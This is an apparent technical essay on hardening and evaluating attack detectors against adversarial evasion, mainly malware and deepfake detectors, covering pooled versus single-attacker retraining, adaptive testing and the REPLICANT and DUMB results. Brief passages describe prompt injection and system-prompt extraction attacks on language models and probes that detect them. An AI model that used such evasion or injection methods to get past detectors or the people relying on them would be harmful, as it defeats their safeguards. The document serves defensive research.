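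These weights are easy to confuse with the probabilities of a mixed strategy, and Zhang and colleagues use them in both ways. The weighted-average argument applies to their min-max formula, where each weight multiplies the loss on a separate altered input. It doesn't apply to their attack, where the weights scale changes that all go into the same input. Zhang and colleagues expect a detector that resists every basic attack separately to resist a mixture as well. That follows if the attacker draws attacks at random, but the example of the packed and injected file shows why it need not follow if the attacker blends them.

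### Trying every strategy

An attacker may also make one version of the file with each strategy and keep whichever evades the detector. The detector stops this attacker only if it catches every version. Zhang and colleagues score detectors this way with a measure they call DSR_all, the share of inputs for which the detector catches every altered version.

DSR_all can't be worked out from a payoff table. The pooled detector misses 15% of files under strategy A, 18% under B and 20% under C, but the table doesn't show whether it misses the same files each time. If mⱼ is the share missed under strategy j, the evasion rate E of the try-all attacker satisfies

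$$\max_j m_j\;\le\;E\;\le\;\min\Big(1,\sum_j m_j\Big)$$

The attacker's evasion rate can range from 20%, if every file missed under A or B is also missed under C, to 15 + 18 + 20 = 53%, if no file is missed under more than one strategy. If the misses are independent, it is 1 − 0.85 × 0.82 × 0.80, or about 44%. To find the actual rate, the defender has to record the result for each file under each strategy and count the files with at least one miss.

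Even these wide bounds can be enough to rank detectors. A try-all attacker gets past specialist A at least 65% of the time, specialist B at least 60% and specialist C at least 70%, because each specialist misses that share of files under a single strategy. The same attacker gets past the pooled detector at most 53% of the time, so the pooled detector is more robust to this attacker than all three specialists, however the misses overlap.

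The phrase "worst case" can refer to either measure. The pooled detector scores 80% on the worst-column measure, where the attacker picks one strategy for all files. It scores somewhere between 47% and 80% on the try-all measure, where the attacker picks a strategy for each file. The inner maximum in adversarial training is also taken separately for each input, so the try-all measure is its natural counterpart in testing.

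An attacker can try every strategy only if they get feedback from the detector or can send several versions without the first alarm ending the attempt. Repeated tries also help within a single strategy, and McFadden and colleagues' attack had up to twenty per file. An evasion rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries.

Image researchers have a standard test called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) reports that a full run on 1,024 images took several hours on a powerful graphics processor, and uses 128 images for its quick evaluations. With 128 images and an accuracy near 70%, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.

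Other evaluations save time by weakening the attack. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out one of the attacks, cuts the number of attack steps from 100 to 40 and tests on a quarter of the images. Its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than those on RobustBench, the public leaderboard that uses the full test. The difference is small here because the omitted attack added little. But removing an attack from a try-all test can only raise the measured robustness on a given set of inputs, so two try-all scores are comparable only if they come from the same attacks at the same settings.

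### MultiRobustBench

The largest public attempt to fill in such a payoff table is for images. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths, which gives a table with 16 rows and 180 columns. The attack types include small changes to every pixel, colour shifts, and distortions that move pixels around.

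Averaging raw accuracies over so many columns would be hard to interpret, because the strongest attacks defeat nearly every classifier. Dai and colleagues instead compare each accuracy with the best that anyone could achieve against that attack. For a classifier h and an attack P, the competitiveness ratio is

$$\text{CR}(h,P)=100\times\frac{\text{acc}(h,P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

Here acc\*(P) is the best achievable accuracy. Its exact value is unknown, so Dai and colleagues approximate it with the accuracy of a fairly small network trained only on P. They rank classifiers separately by the average ratio across attacks and by the lowest ratio.

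In the invented example, using detection rates in place of accuracies, the pooled detector's ratios are 89.5, 86.3 and 84.2, averaging 86.7. Specialist A's are 100, 42.1 and 36.8, averaging 59.6. The ratio makes the same comparison as the shortfall but treats hard strategies differently. If a specialist catches 20% of attacks using some strategy and the pooled detector catches 18%, the shortfall is only 2 points and the ratio is 90, yet 82% of those attacks still get past the pooled detector. It therefore makes sense to report the detection rate alongside either measure.

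The best average ratio on the leaderboard was 67.76, but the best worst-case ratio was 3.30. Every classifier therefore had at least one attack against which its accuracy was at most 3.3% of a specialist's, which is below the 10% that random guessing among CIFAR-10's ten classes would give. The three classifiers with the best worst-case ratios ranked fourth to sixth on average. Dai and colleagues found that longer training could raise the average while lowering the worst case, mainly because of one type of distortion. Reporting only the average would have made this look like an improvement.

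MultiRobustBench adds a stability constant, which measures how sharply accuracy changes between an attack available in training and a test attack of similar difficulty. For malware, a large value might mean that a detector trained on files with 1,000 appended bytes does much worse when the attacker appends 1,010. Its website advises using the constant only to compare defences trained on the same attacks.

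The leaderboard is still in use, but researchers seem to treat it more as a source of older defences to compare against than as a record of the current best. Its website invites new defences and attacks, but the models that Wang and colleagues took from it in 2026 for some of their comparisons come from work published between 2020 and 2022. They also used their own weighted average for their main results instead of the competitiveness ratio. The leaderboard tests attack types separately, so it doesn't measure what happens when an attacker combines them.

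### Testing on strategies left out of training

The pooled detector trained on strategies A, B and C, so its row does not directly measure its robustness to a strategy D. The defender can estimate that robustness by keeping one strategy out of training and using it only for testing. Dai and colleagues describe this with two sets, the attacks that can occur at test time and the attacks that the defender can use in training. The defender has full knowledge if the sets are equal, partial knowledge if they overlap without being equal, and no knowledge if they share nothing.

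The specialists' rows already contain held-out results. Specialist A never trained on B or C, so its 40% and 35% measure how well its robustness transfers to them. To get held-out results for the pooled method, the defender can train three more detectors, each on two of the three strategies, and test each on the strategy left out. These tests estimate how well pooling works against a new strategy, although each detector is trained on one strategy fewer than the one the defender would deploy.

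The test files must also be new. If the same malware file appears in training with strategy A's changes and in testing with strategy C's, the detector may catch it only because it recognises the original file. The defender should therefore divide the original files into training and test sets before altering any of them. The held-out results also mustn't influence the design, because a defender who tries ten versions of the detector and keeps the one that does best on C has in effect used C for training.

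If the defender is unsure which changes the attacker can make, the held-out strategy should use a change that appears nowhere in training, such as renaming sections. If the defender is unsure how the attacker chooses changes, the held-out strategy should use the same changes as in training but choose them by a different rule. A test set altered by a slightly newer version of an attack tool used in training would be too easy for either purpose.

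A held-out score also needs a comparison. Suppose a detector trained on strategies A and B catches 60% of attacks from C. If the original detector caught 25% and a specialist trained on C catches 95%, retraining on A and B has achieved half of the possible improvement. If the original detector already caught 58%, retraining has achieved almost nothing.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) applies a held-out design to 40 pretrained image models, training each to resist one type of attack, in which every pixel may change by a small amount. It then tests them under five conditions: clean images, the same type of attack, two attacks with different limits on the total change, and common corruptions such as blur and snow. Only the last three are held out in the sense used here, although the paper describes all five as unseen in training. A score that adds up all five therefore mixes robustness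 to new attacks with performance on familiar inputs.

That paper combines its results in two ways. The sum score adds up the accuracies, so a high accuracy in one condition can make up for a poor one elsewhere. The Borda score, which comes from voting theory, ranks the models separately for each dataset and condition, then gives each model a point for every model it beats. In the invented table, the sum scores are 170, 180, 175 and 247, and the Borda scores are 3, 5, 4 and 6. The pooled detector has the highest score on both, but it leads by 67 points on the sum score and by only one on the Borda score, because it comes second in every column and the Borda score depends only on rank. In the paper's own results, the models in second and third place by Borda score swap places under the sum score.

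### Attacking the hardened detector again

A defender can fill in a payoff table with less computation by running each attack once against the original detector, storing the evasions and testing every retrained detector on them. The table would look the same as one made by rerunning the attacks against each retrained detector, but it would only measure how well each detector catches old evasions, which are much like those it trained on.

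Suppose the generator for strategy A has learned to append bytes from one particular benign program. The retrained detector learns to flag those bytes and catches 95% of the stored evasions. After more training against the new detector, the generator takes bytes from a different program, and the detection rate drops to 60%. The attacker has the same list of changes and the same way of learning which to use, so this is still strategy A, and its column should show 60%.

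Before claiming that a detector is robust, the defender therefore has to test it against an adaptive attacker, one who trains or adjusts the attack against the detector as it now stands. With an evasion generator, the test could run as follows:

1. Fix the hardened detector and its threshold.
2. Train one generator from scratch against it, and continue training the old generator as well.
3. Repeat with several random seeds, and keep training until the evasion rate stops rising.
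4. Run the generators on malicious files that neither they nor the detector have trained on.
5. Discard outputs that no longer do any harm.
6. Enter the detection rate against the most successful generator in the table.

The defender should choose that generator using a separate set of files, because choosing the best of several on the test files would slightly exaggerate its success.

A low evasion rate in this test may only mean that the generator is weak. Comparing attackers with different amounts of access can reveal this. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack works better under the same limits on changes, the white-box attack is a poor one. The defender can also remove those limits. If the evasion rate doesn't then rise to nearly 100%, something is wrong with the attack.

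A standard set of attacks can't replace attacks written for a particular defence, because its designers couldn't anticipate every defence. Dai and colleagues accept only models that give the same output each time, have usable gradients and run no optimisation while classifying, because their attacks may give inaccurate results on other models. AutoAttack has a special setting for defences that use randomness, and *Ensemble everything everywhere* used that setting for its final evaluation. A defence with another unusual feature may need an attack written for it.

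Generators for held-out strategies also have to train against the hardened detector. The defender keeps strategy C out of the detector's training, but an attacker who uses C can still study the finished detector. If the defender tests with evasions that C's generator learned against an older detector, a good score may only show that those evasions don't transfer to the new one.

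## The case for training against one strong attacker

If an attack generator is strong enough and searches widely enough, it will find the evasions that weaker attackers would find, so a detector that stops it should stop them too. On this argument, a defender who doesn't know the attacker's strategy does better to train against one such generator than to collect and train on every known kind of attack. One specialist should then do well in every column of the payoff table, including the columns for attacks it never trained on.

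### Why a strong attack might cover weaker ones

The idea comes from work on images. Mądry and colleagues trained their classifiers on projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes an image in many small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and moves the image back within the permitted limits if a step takes it outside them. They argue that PGD does about as much damage as any attack that relies on gradients, so a network that resists PGD should resist the others. *Efficient Two-Step Adversarial Defense for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that training on a single-step gradient attack gives no protection against multi-step attacks. Training on PGD is slower than single-step training because each extra step needs another pass back through the network.

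Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, state a version for malware that doesn't depend on gradients. They treat evasion as a series of choices from a fixed capability set. A policy π earns 1 if the file gets past the detector within a maximum number of changes and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected reward V(π) is its evasion rate. Let π\* be the best possible policy. They call a detector robust with probability p if V(π\*) = 1 − p. Any other policy limited to the same changes then satisfies

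$$V(\pi)\;\le\;V(\pi^*)=1-p$$

For example, if the best policy gets 4% of files past the detector, no other rule for choosing among the same changes can get more than 4% past it. The limit also applies to an attacker who switches between rules at random, or who tries every rule on every file. But a defender never has π\*, only a trained policy whose evasion rate is a lower bound on V(π\*).

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested the approach on a neural network from a commercial antivirus product, which reads a log of a program's behavior in a sandbox. Their policy could add entries to the log or replace existing ones, such as file names, as long as a real program could have produced the result. With up to 1,000 changes per log, it got 73.8% of the malware past the original detector. After 15 rounds of retraining, a new policy trained from scratch got none through with the same limit and 1.6%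 through with 2,000 changes. Accuracy on unaltered files stayed at about 99%. Retraining on gradient-based attacks, which often produce logs that don't correspond to any real program, left the evasion rate at about 72%.

All the learning attackers in these tests learned in the same way and chose from the same list of changes, so the results don't show how the detector would fare against an attacker using a different rule. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also warn that training on one attack can reduce robustness to others. They recommend training with all the changes that real attackers could make, and only those.

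### How REPLICANT chooses its changes

McFadden and colleagues extended this method and tested the hardened detectors against an attack with a different rule. Their generator, REPLICANT, alters Android malware by inserting gadgets, which are self-contained pieces of code from harmless apps. They worked out in advance how each gadget changes an app's features, so they don't have to rebuild the app at every step. For retraining, they use a white-box version that works as follows:

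1. The policy reads the app's feature vector, 10,000 yes-or-no entries that record such things as permissions and network addresses.
2. It assigns a probability to each of 3,143 gadgets, leaving out any that would add nothing new or would clash with gadgets already inserted.
3. It draws one gadget at random with these probabilities and adds it.
4. The detector scores the altered app, and the policy earns a reward if the score has fallen.
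5. The attempt ends when the detector labels the app benign or when the policy has added 100 gadgets.

Let f(sₜ) be the detector's confidence that the app is malicious after t gadgets. The reward for the next gadget, and the total for an attempt that uses T gadgets, are

$$r_t=5\,\big[f(s_t)-f(s_{t+1})\big],\qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t=5\,\big[f(s_0)-f(s_T)\big]$$

The intermediate scores cancel, except for the effect of a slight discount on later rewards, so the total reward depends almost entirely on how far the score has fallen by the end. The policy can therefore learn to insert a gadget that does little by itself but makes a later one more effective.

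Training also encourages varied evasions. The policy draws its gadgets at random instead of always taking the most likely one, and it gets a small bonus for spreading its probabilities widely. Collecting evasions throughout training, not only at the end, adds more variety.

Doubling the policy's training every five rounds had its clearest effect at round 11. In a test over five seeds, the number of new evasions rose from 541 in round 10 to 3,444 in round 11. With a fixed amount of training, it fell from 134 to 88.

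### The comparison with a greedy attack

McFadden and colleagues compared REPLICANT with APG, an attack that Pierazzi and colleagues designed to work on one file at a time, without learning from earlier files. APG ranks the gadgets by how much each lowers the detector's score, then adds them in that order. It always makes the same choices for a given file and detector. In tests by Pierazzi and colleagues, APG took less than two minutes per file on average to evade a hardened detector.

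McFadden and colleagues retrained each of seven detectors for 15 rounds on one attack or the other. Two of the detectors, SVM and SecSVM, are linear, so each feature adds a fixed amount to the score. RF is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and the other four are neural networks. They repeated everything with ten random seeds and two training years, and tested on malware from the two years after training. Both attackers had white-box access to the hardened detectors. The table gives the mean evasion rates in percent.

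| Detector | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on REPLICANT, attacked by APG | Trained on APG, attacked by REPLICANT | Trained on APG, attacked by APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 9.8 | 10.1 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| SecSVM | 8.9 | 9.3 | 48.4 | 49.3 |
| RF | 1.9 | 3.7 | 77.4 | 7.8 |
| DeepDrebin | 7.2 | 17.2 | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| RAMDA | 16.0 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 19.6 |
| HCC | 18.2 | 51.2 | 25.7 | 46.6 |
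| DRMD | 7.6 | 8.8 | 86.4 | 12.2 |
| **Mean** | **9.9** | **16.3** | **62.4** | **35.6** |

On average, the REPLICANT specialists did better against both attacks. They let through 16.3% of APG's files without having trained on APG, while the APG specialists let through 35.6%. Based on these averages, a defender could choose the REPLICANT specialists without knowing which attacker to expect.

The advantage against APG comes almost entirely from the two linear detectors. APG's mean evasion rate against the other five is 19.0% after training on REPLICANT and 20.0% after training on APG. HCC and DeepDrebin did slightly worse against APG after training on REPLICANT than after training on APG (51.2% vs. 46.6% for HCC, 17.2% vs. 13.6% for DeepDrebin), though the confidence intervals overlap for both. The advantage against REPLICANT is much better supported. It appears in all seven detectors, and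 without the linear ones, REPLICANT's mean evasion rate is 10.2% after training on REPLICANT and 57.7% after training on APG.

These evasion rates cover only malware that the detectors catch when it is unaltered, so a rate of 9.9% doesn't mean that the detector catches 90% of all malware. Before any hardening, detectors trained on 2021 apps missed 63.8% of 2022 malware even without an attack.

### The loss on ordinary files

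Retraining on REPLICANT also reduced performance on unaltered apps more than retraining on APG did in the first month of testing. The mean F1 score fell from 80.4% to 74.8%, a loss of 5.6 points, compared with 3.1 points for APG. Nearly all of the loss from REPLICANT came from SecSVM (17.9 points), DRMD (10.9) and SVM (8.0). Over three years, however, mean F1 was highest after retraining on REPLICANT, at 29.5%, compared with 27.8% after retraining on APG and 26.7% with no retraining. All three scores were far below those from the first month.

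McFadden and colleagues don't set the detectors to the same false-positive rate before comparing them, so some of the REPLICANT specialists may catch more attacks partly because they flag more samples overall. The two linear detectors, which account for most of the advantage against APG, had first-month F1 scores at least 7 points lower after training on REPLICANT than after training on APG. A looser threshold is a less likely explanation for RAMDA, because its REPLICANT specialist had a higher F1 than its APG specialist (79.6% against 77.5%) and still cut REPLICANT's evasion rate to 16.0%, compared with 86.9% for the APG specialist.

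### Strength, variety or number

McFadden and colleagues attribute the result to REPLICANT's greater variety. They argue that APG is greedy and deterministic, so each round exposes the detector to only a small part of the capability set, while REPLICANT's random draws cover many more combinations.

The linear SVM fits this account well. In the paper's black-box tests, each attack got 99.1% of malware past an ordinary SVM when the attacker's substitute was also an SVM. Yet retraining on REPLICANT left an evasion rate of about 10%, while retraining on APG left one of about 100%. Because each feature has a fixed weight in a linear detector, APG will tend to use the same few gadgets for every file. Retraining makes those gadgets less useful, but APG can then switch to the next few. With 3,143 gadgets available, 15 rounds may cover only a small share of them.

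But the number of evasions could explain the result just as well. An appendix to the paper gives the number of unique evasions from each of 15 rounds of retraining on REPLICANT, about 52,000 in total, but no count for APG. APG probably supplied far fewer, because it follows one fixed route per file in each round, while REPLICANT attacks the same files repeatedly during training and keeps every new success. The comparison doesn't hold the number of evasions equal, so it can't separate the effect of quantity from that of variety.

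A fairer test would give both detectors the same number of evasions. Retraining a detector on evasions found by choosing gadgets at random would also help, since random choice provides variety without skill. McFadden and colleagues use a random attacker elsewhere in the paper, but not for retraining.

An older experiment, in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018), comes closer to separating the two. It describes Windows programs by which of 22,761 system functions they call, and lets the attacker add calls but not remove them. Two of its attacks follow the gradient in the same way and differ only in how they finally round fractional values to "present" or "absent". One uses a fixed cutoff and the other draws a random cutoff for each feature. Both got 99.7% of malware past the ordinary detector, and each supplied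 one altered version of every malicious file per pass through the training data.

With random rounding, the detector saw about 4 times as many distinct malicious examples as in ordinary training, compared with 2.6 times with fixed rounding. An attack from earlier work, which neither detector had trained on, got past the random-rounding detector 35.0% of the time and the fixed-rounding detector 99.2% of the time. The two training methods used attacks of roughly equal strength and roughly the same total number of examples, so the result supports the idea that more varied examples make a detector more robust. However, the random-rounding detector also had a higher false-positive rate (11.8% compared with 9.6%), which may account for some of the gain.

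*Phantomware* (2026) gives examples in which retraining on a few evasions worked better than retraining on many. In one, which the paper presents as an extreme case, MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes, caught only one of ten test files from the Vflooder malware family. After retraining on five evasions from an attack that extends the file header, it caught the rest. Retraining on 49 evasions from a different attack didn't produce a comparable improvement. The paper attributes the result to how far the new files differed from the original malware. That differs from what McFadden and colleagues mean by variety, which is how much the evasions differ from one another.

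Evidence is mixed on whether increasing the number of adversarial examples is enough to improve a detector. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), going from 1,500 to 6,000 feature-space examples did not help against an attack that changes real files. The paper suggests that the two kinds of attack explore different regions, so more examples from the wrong region wouldn't help. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2024) found that Android detectors can benefit from more adversarial examples, and suggests that the benefit is greater when the original malware is varied. The size of REPLICANT's training set may therefore well have contributed, but its results can't show by how much.

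### Evasions that the stronger attack missed

REPLICANT is the stronger attack on average, but it misses some evasions that APG finds. Against the HCC detector hardened on REPLICANT, REPLICANT got 18.2% of files through and APG got 51.2%. Both attacks chose from the same gadgets. If they could also add the same number, the best possible policy must have an evasion rate of at least 51.2%, almost three times what REPLICANT achieved. A defender who tested the detector only with REPLICANT would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

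APG also did better than REPLICANT against five of the other six REPLICANT specialists, mostly by small margins. This is understandable, since retraining had removed the weaknesses that REPLICANT tends to find. Still, it makes the theorem of Tsingenopoulos and colleagues less reassuring in practice. The theorem guarantees robustness against the best policy, and a learned policy can be much weaker than the best one even when it wins most comparisons.

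APG was unseen only in that the REPLICANT specialists had not trained on its rule for choosing gadgets. They had trained on evasions built from the same gadgets. The comparison therefore applies to a defender who knows what attackers can do but not how they will choose. It doesn't apply to a defender who is unsure which gadgets attackers have. When McFadden and colleagues gave attackers gadgets withheld from retraining, much of the robustness disappeared. APG is also the only unseen attack in the comparison, so how the detectors would do against a third rule is unknown.

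### When one attacker is enough

Training on one attacker is a reasonable choice when the defender has a reliable list of the changes that real attackers can make and a generator that explores the list widely. The defender can check how widely the generator explores by running a different attack, limited to the same changes, against the hardened detector. If that attack does much better than the generator, as APG did against HCC, the generator has missed evasions that the list allows. Adding the other attack's evasions to the training data is a step towards pooling.

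Without a reliable list of the changes attackers can make, training on one attacker relies on real attackers using the changes the defender thought of. A stronger generator helps little, because it only searches the same list more thoroughly. The defender would do better to spend the effort finding out what else attackers can change.

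## The case for pooling attacks across strategies

A defender who doesn't know which strategy attackers will use can train one detector on labelled attacks from every known strategy. The defender then doesn't have to rely on one generator to find every evasion that other attackers would find. For example, the HCC detector that McFadden and colleagues hardened on REPLICANT still let through about half of APG's files. Adding APG's evasions to its training data might help, but how much is hard to predict, because the HCC detector trained only on APG did almost as badly against those evasions. A defender who pools attacks is betting that one detector can learn to stop several strategies without becoming much worse at stopping each of them.

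### The pooled objective

Suppose the defender knows of m strategies, and let aⱼ(x) be the altered version of a malicious input x that strategy j produces. The pooled detector's parameters θ minimize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{benign}}\big[L(f_\theta(x),-1)\big]+\sum_{j=0}^{m} w_j\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{malicious}}\big[L(f_\theta(a_j(x)),+1)\big]$$

The weights wⱼ add up to 1. Strategy 0 leaves the input unchanged, which keeps unaltered malware in the training data.

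The sum over j is also the average loss against an attacker who uses strategy j with probability wⱼ. Equal weights therefore assume that every strategy is equally common. Defenders with evidence about how often attackers use each strategy can set the weights to match it. Without such evidence, they can look for weights that guard against the most damaging mixture of strategies, but that is a separate approach with its own difficulties.

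With equal weighting, the weight each strategy gets also depends on how the defender draws up the list. Suppose the list contains packing, injecting benign sections and renaming sections, each with a weight of one third. If the defender finds a second packing tool and lists it separately, packing's total weight rises to half and the other two fall to a quarter each, even though attackers haven't changed their behavior.

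By default, a retraining loop weights each attack generator by the number of its evasions that are stored. If three generators attack the same 1,000 files and get 900, 300 and 100 of them past the detector, the first supplies 69% of the new training examples and the third 8%. To weight them equally, the defender has to draw the same number of examples from each generator or scale each generator's losses to compensate.

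### When pooling is a good bet

In the invented payoff table, specialist A catches more attacks than the pooled detector only if strategy A makes up more than about 81% of them. The threshold is this high because the specialist leads by only 10 points on A and trails by an average of 43.5 points on B and C.

In general, let p be the share of attacks that use the specialist's own strategy, with the rest split equally among the others. Let g be the specialist's lead on its own strategy and ℓ its average deficit on the others. The specialist is the better choice when

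$$p>\frac{\ell}{g+\ell}$$

Now suppose the strategies conflict, so learning to stop one makes the detector worse at stopping another, and the pooled detector catches only 60%, 55% and 50% of attacks from the three strategies. Specialist A's lead on its own strategy grows to 35 points, and its average deficit on the others shrinks to 15. Its threshold falls to 0.30, and the same calculation gives 0.24 for specialist B and 0.28 for specialist C. If attackers use all three strategies equally often, any of the specialists now catches more than the pooled detector. The pooled detector still has the highest catch rate on its weakest strategy, at 50% compared with 40% or less for the specialists.

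A row this poor would be a sign of a problem in training, because with equal weights the pooled detector could have adopted specialist B's parameters, which give a better average. Either the training failed to find good parameters, or the detector learned the training attacks in a way that doesn't carry over to new files. A small gap could also arise because the loss and the detection rate aren't quite the same thing. The defender can't work out which kind of row to expect from the arithmetic alone and would need experiments to find out.

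### Coverage, shared traces and sheer numbers

Pooling could help because the detector learns to catch each strategy in its training data. It could also help because several strategies leave the same traces. For example, packing and encryption both make a file's bytes look more random, and a detector that learns to detect this may catch a third tool that does the same. Finally, pooling usually means more attack examples, which could help even if they all came from one strategy.

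The defender can separate these explanations by holding the number of attack examples fixed. One detector trains on 3,000 evasions from A, and another on 1,000 each from A, B and C. If the second detector still catches more attacks from B and C, the number of examples isn't the reason. A third detector can train on 1,500 evasions each from A and B, and none from C. If it catches more of C than the original detector does, A and B must share some traces with C.

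Coverage can't be the whole explanation for the results in *BASIS* (2026), a paper on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read. *BASIS* trains a small classifier, or probe, on each of six types of injection, and another on a mixture of all six. Probes trained on one type usually had a log-loss of 0.15–0.27 on the other types, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of roughly 76–86%. The mixed probe's log-loss was 0.03–0.04, or about 96–97%. On every type, it had a lower loss than even the probe trained only on that type. Coverage alone wouldn't give it that advantage, so the benefit must come from shared traces or from additional examples. Training a probe on a mixture the same size as the single-type training sets would show which.

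Attack families can share traces so strong that a detector hardly needs training on a family to catch its attacks. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tests a detector of attempts to make a language model reveal its hidden instructions. Each of four attack families is left out in turn, and the detector is trained on the other three. It caught every attack from three of the left-out families and 99.9% of those from the fourth, with no false positives. This doesn't show that pooling was necessary, because a detector trained on a single family might have done just as well.

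A single attack did nearly as well in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), which trains detectors of altered images on one of eight attacks and tests them on the rest. After training on FGSM, which takes a single step along the gradient, the detector averaged 99.80% accuracy on the other gradient-based attacks. It did less well on TIPIM, which the paper treats as a different kind of attack, with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for altered and unaltered images) of 84.39%. The number of attacks in a pool is therefore a poor measure of its variety. A defender building a pool from these eight attacks would gain little from adding another relative of FGSM and probably quite a lot from adding TIPIM.

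Similarly, *DAMAGE* (2025) examines 19 "humanizers" and paraphrasers, tools that reword text and that people can use to hide that a machine wrote it. It reports that its detector generalises across humanizers and stayed fairly robust against a rewriting model trained specifically to defeat it. The second test is more useful because it used an adaptive attacker rather than another tool from the list.

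Testing a detector on the same attacks used to train it can't distinguish between these explanations. *Phantomware* criticizes EXE-scanner for this kind of testing. EXE-scanner is a malware detector trained only on altered files and meant to run alongside an ordinary detector. Its designers tested it with the attacks that had produced its training data, so its performance against other attacks is unknown. *Phantomware* also points out that the supply of adversarial examples depends on how much malware the defender has and how often the attacks succeed. Pooling increases that supply somewhat, since each file can yield an evasion from every strategy, but it doesn't make the underlying malware more varied.

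### The DUMB deepfake benchmark

*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) reports the experiment that best matches the fixed-number design. (DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance, the ways an attacker's situation can differ from the defender's.) They retrained five deepfake detectors on attacks from FGSM, PGD and a third method, FPBA, which disturbs an image's frequencies as well as its pixels. No attack could change any pixel value by more than 9/255 of its range. Altered images always made up 20% of the training data, split equally when there was more than one attack. A detector trained on all three attacks therefore had a third as many examples of each as a detector trained on that attack alone.

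The table gives evasion rates in percent, averaged over the five detectors. The test and training images come from the same dataset, and the attacker computes the attack on a detector with the same architecture as the defender's.

| Attacks used in retraining | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| PGD only | 0.1 | 31.1 | 29.5 |
| FGSM only | 50.6 | 0.4 | 43.4 |
| FPBA only | 52.3 | 32.1 | 1.4 |
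| The two attacks other than the one tested | 29.7 | 29.7 | 35.7 |
| All three | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The pooled detector is almost as good as each specialist on the specialist's own attack, and far better on the other two. By the break-even rule, the FGSM specialist would be the better choice only if FGSM made up more than 97% of attacks, and the other two specialists would need an even larger share. The pooled detector was trained on the same total number of attack examples as each specialist, so extra examples can't explain the result.

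Leaving any one attack out of training raises its evasion rate from under 2% to about 30% or more. Serrano and colleagues conclude that training should cover attacks comprehensively. But a held-out attack still evades detection far less often than it does with no retraining. Training on two attacks achieved 60–70% of the full pool's reduction in evasion by the third. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from traces the attacks share, and the rest from training on each attack directly.

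Pooling two attacks didn't always protect against a third better than training on one. FPBA evaded detectors trained on PGD alone 29.5% of the time and those trained on both PGD and FGSM 35.7% of the time. Because the total number of attack examples was fixed, adding FGSM meant removing half of the PGD examples, which seem to have been more useful. Against FGSM, training on two attacks was only slightly better than training on one. But PGD evaded detectors trained on both other attacks 29.7% of the time, compared with over 50% for detectors trained on either alone.

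The results change when the attacker computes the attack on a different architecture from the detector's. The evasion rate, averaged over the three attacks, was 68.7% with no retraining, 34.2% after retraining on PGD and 20.1% after retraining on all three. Serrano and colleagues also retrained on attacks computed with surrogates, which are detectors of other architectures that stand in for the one under attack. Retraining on PGD attacks from several surrogates reduced the evasion rate to 14.4%, so using several surrogates helped more than adding the other two attacks. Retraining on all three attacks with all the surrogates reduced it to 6.2%.

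When the attacker did use the defender's architecture, that extra variety made the detectors easier to evade. Those trained on all attacks and surrogates had an evasion rate of 5.2%, compared with 1.1% for those trained on all three attacks without surrogates. The same 20% of the training data had to cover many more combinations. Most of the increase came from a few cases, such as FPBA against the SPSL detector, where the evasion rate was 21.4%.

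None of these gains held up well on a different collection of deepfakes. On that collection, 53.0% of attacks got past the original detectors when the architectures matched, and 59.1% got past the pooled ones. Retraining on FPBA alone gave the lowest rate, 47.5%. For every held-out attack, the evasion rate was higher after retraining on the other two than with no retraining. The average effect is less certain than these figures suggest, because the paper's relative measure sometimes shows the opposite. For PGD training, that measure shows a 10.3% improvement on the new collection even though the mean evasion rate rose. Performance on unaltered images from the new collection improved slightly, so the problem seems specific to attacked images.

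The evasion rates are also low because the test was easy. Serrano and colleagues computed every attack on the original detectors, then tested the retrained detectors on those same attacks. The comparison between rows is still informative, but the 1.1% figure doesn't measure robustness to an adaptive attacker.

### When robustness to one change costs robustness to another

The main objection to pooling is that no detector may be able to resist all the strategies at once. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for a simple statistical model. Each input belongs to class y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and has one strong clue and d weak ones:

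$$x_0=\begin{cases}\;\;\,y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad\quad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}(y\eta,\,1),\quad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

Each weak clue barely predicts the class by itself, but the clues combined predict it reliably. Their sum divided by √d has mean yα and standard deviation 1, so with α = 3 its sign matches the class 99.9% of the time.

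One attacker may change every feature by up to 2η (an ℓ∞ limit). This can shift the average of every weak clue from yη to −yη, so that together they indicate the wrong class, but it barely affects the strong clue if d is large. The other attacker may change any features as long as the sizes of the changes add up to at most 2 (an ℓ₁ limit). This can turn the strong clue from +1 to −1, but it barely changes the sum of thousands of weak ones. A classifier that relies on the strong clue therefore resists the ℓ∞ attacker and fails against the ℓ₁ attacker, while one that relies on the weak clues does the opposite.

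Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can do better than guessing on average across the two attacks. It's easy to see why:

1. Take an input from class +1 and let the ℓ∞ attacker shift its weak clues. Its strong clue still looks like class +1, and its weak clues look like class −1.
2. Take an input from class −1 and let the ℓ₁ attacker flip its strong clue. Its strong clue now looks like class +1, and its weak clues still look like class −1.
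3. The two kinds of altered input have exactly the same distribution, so the classifier can't tell them apart. Its error rates on them must add up to at least 1.
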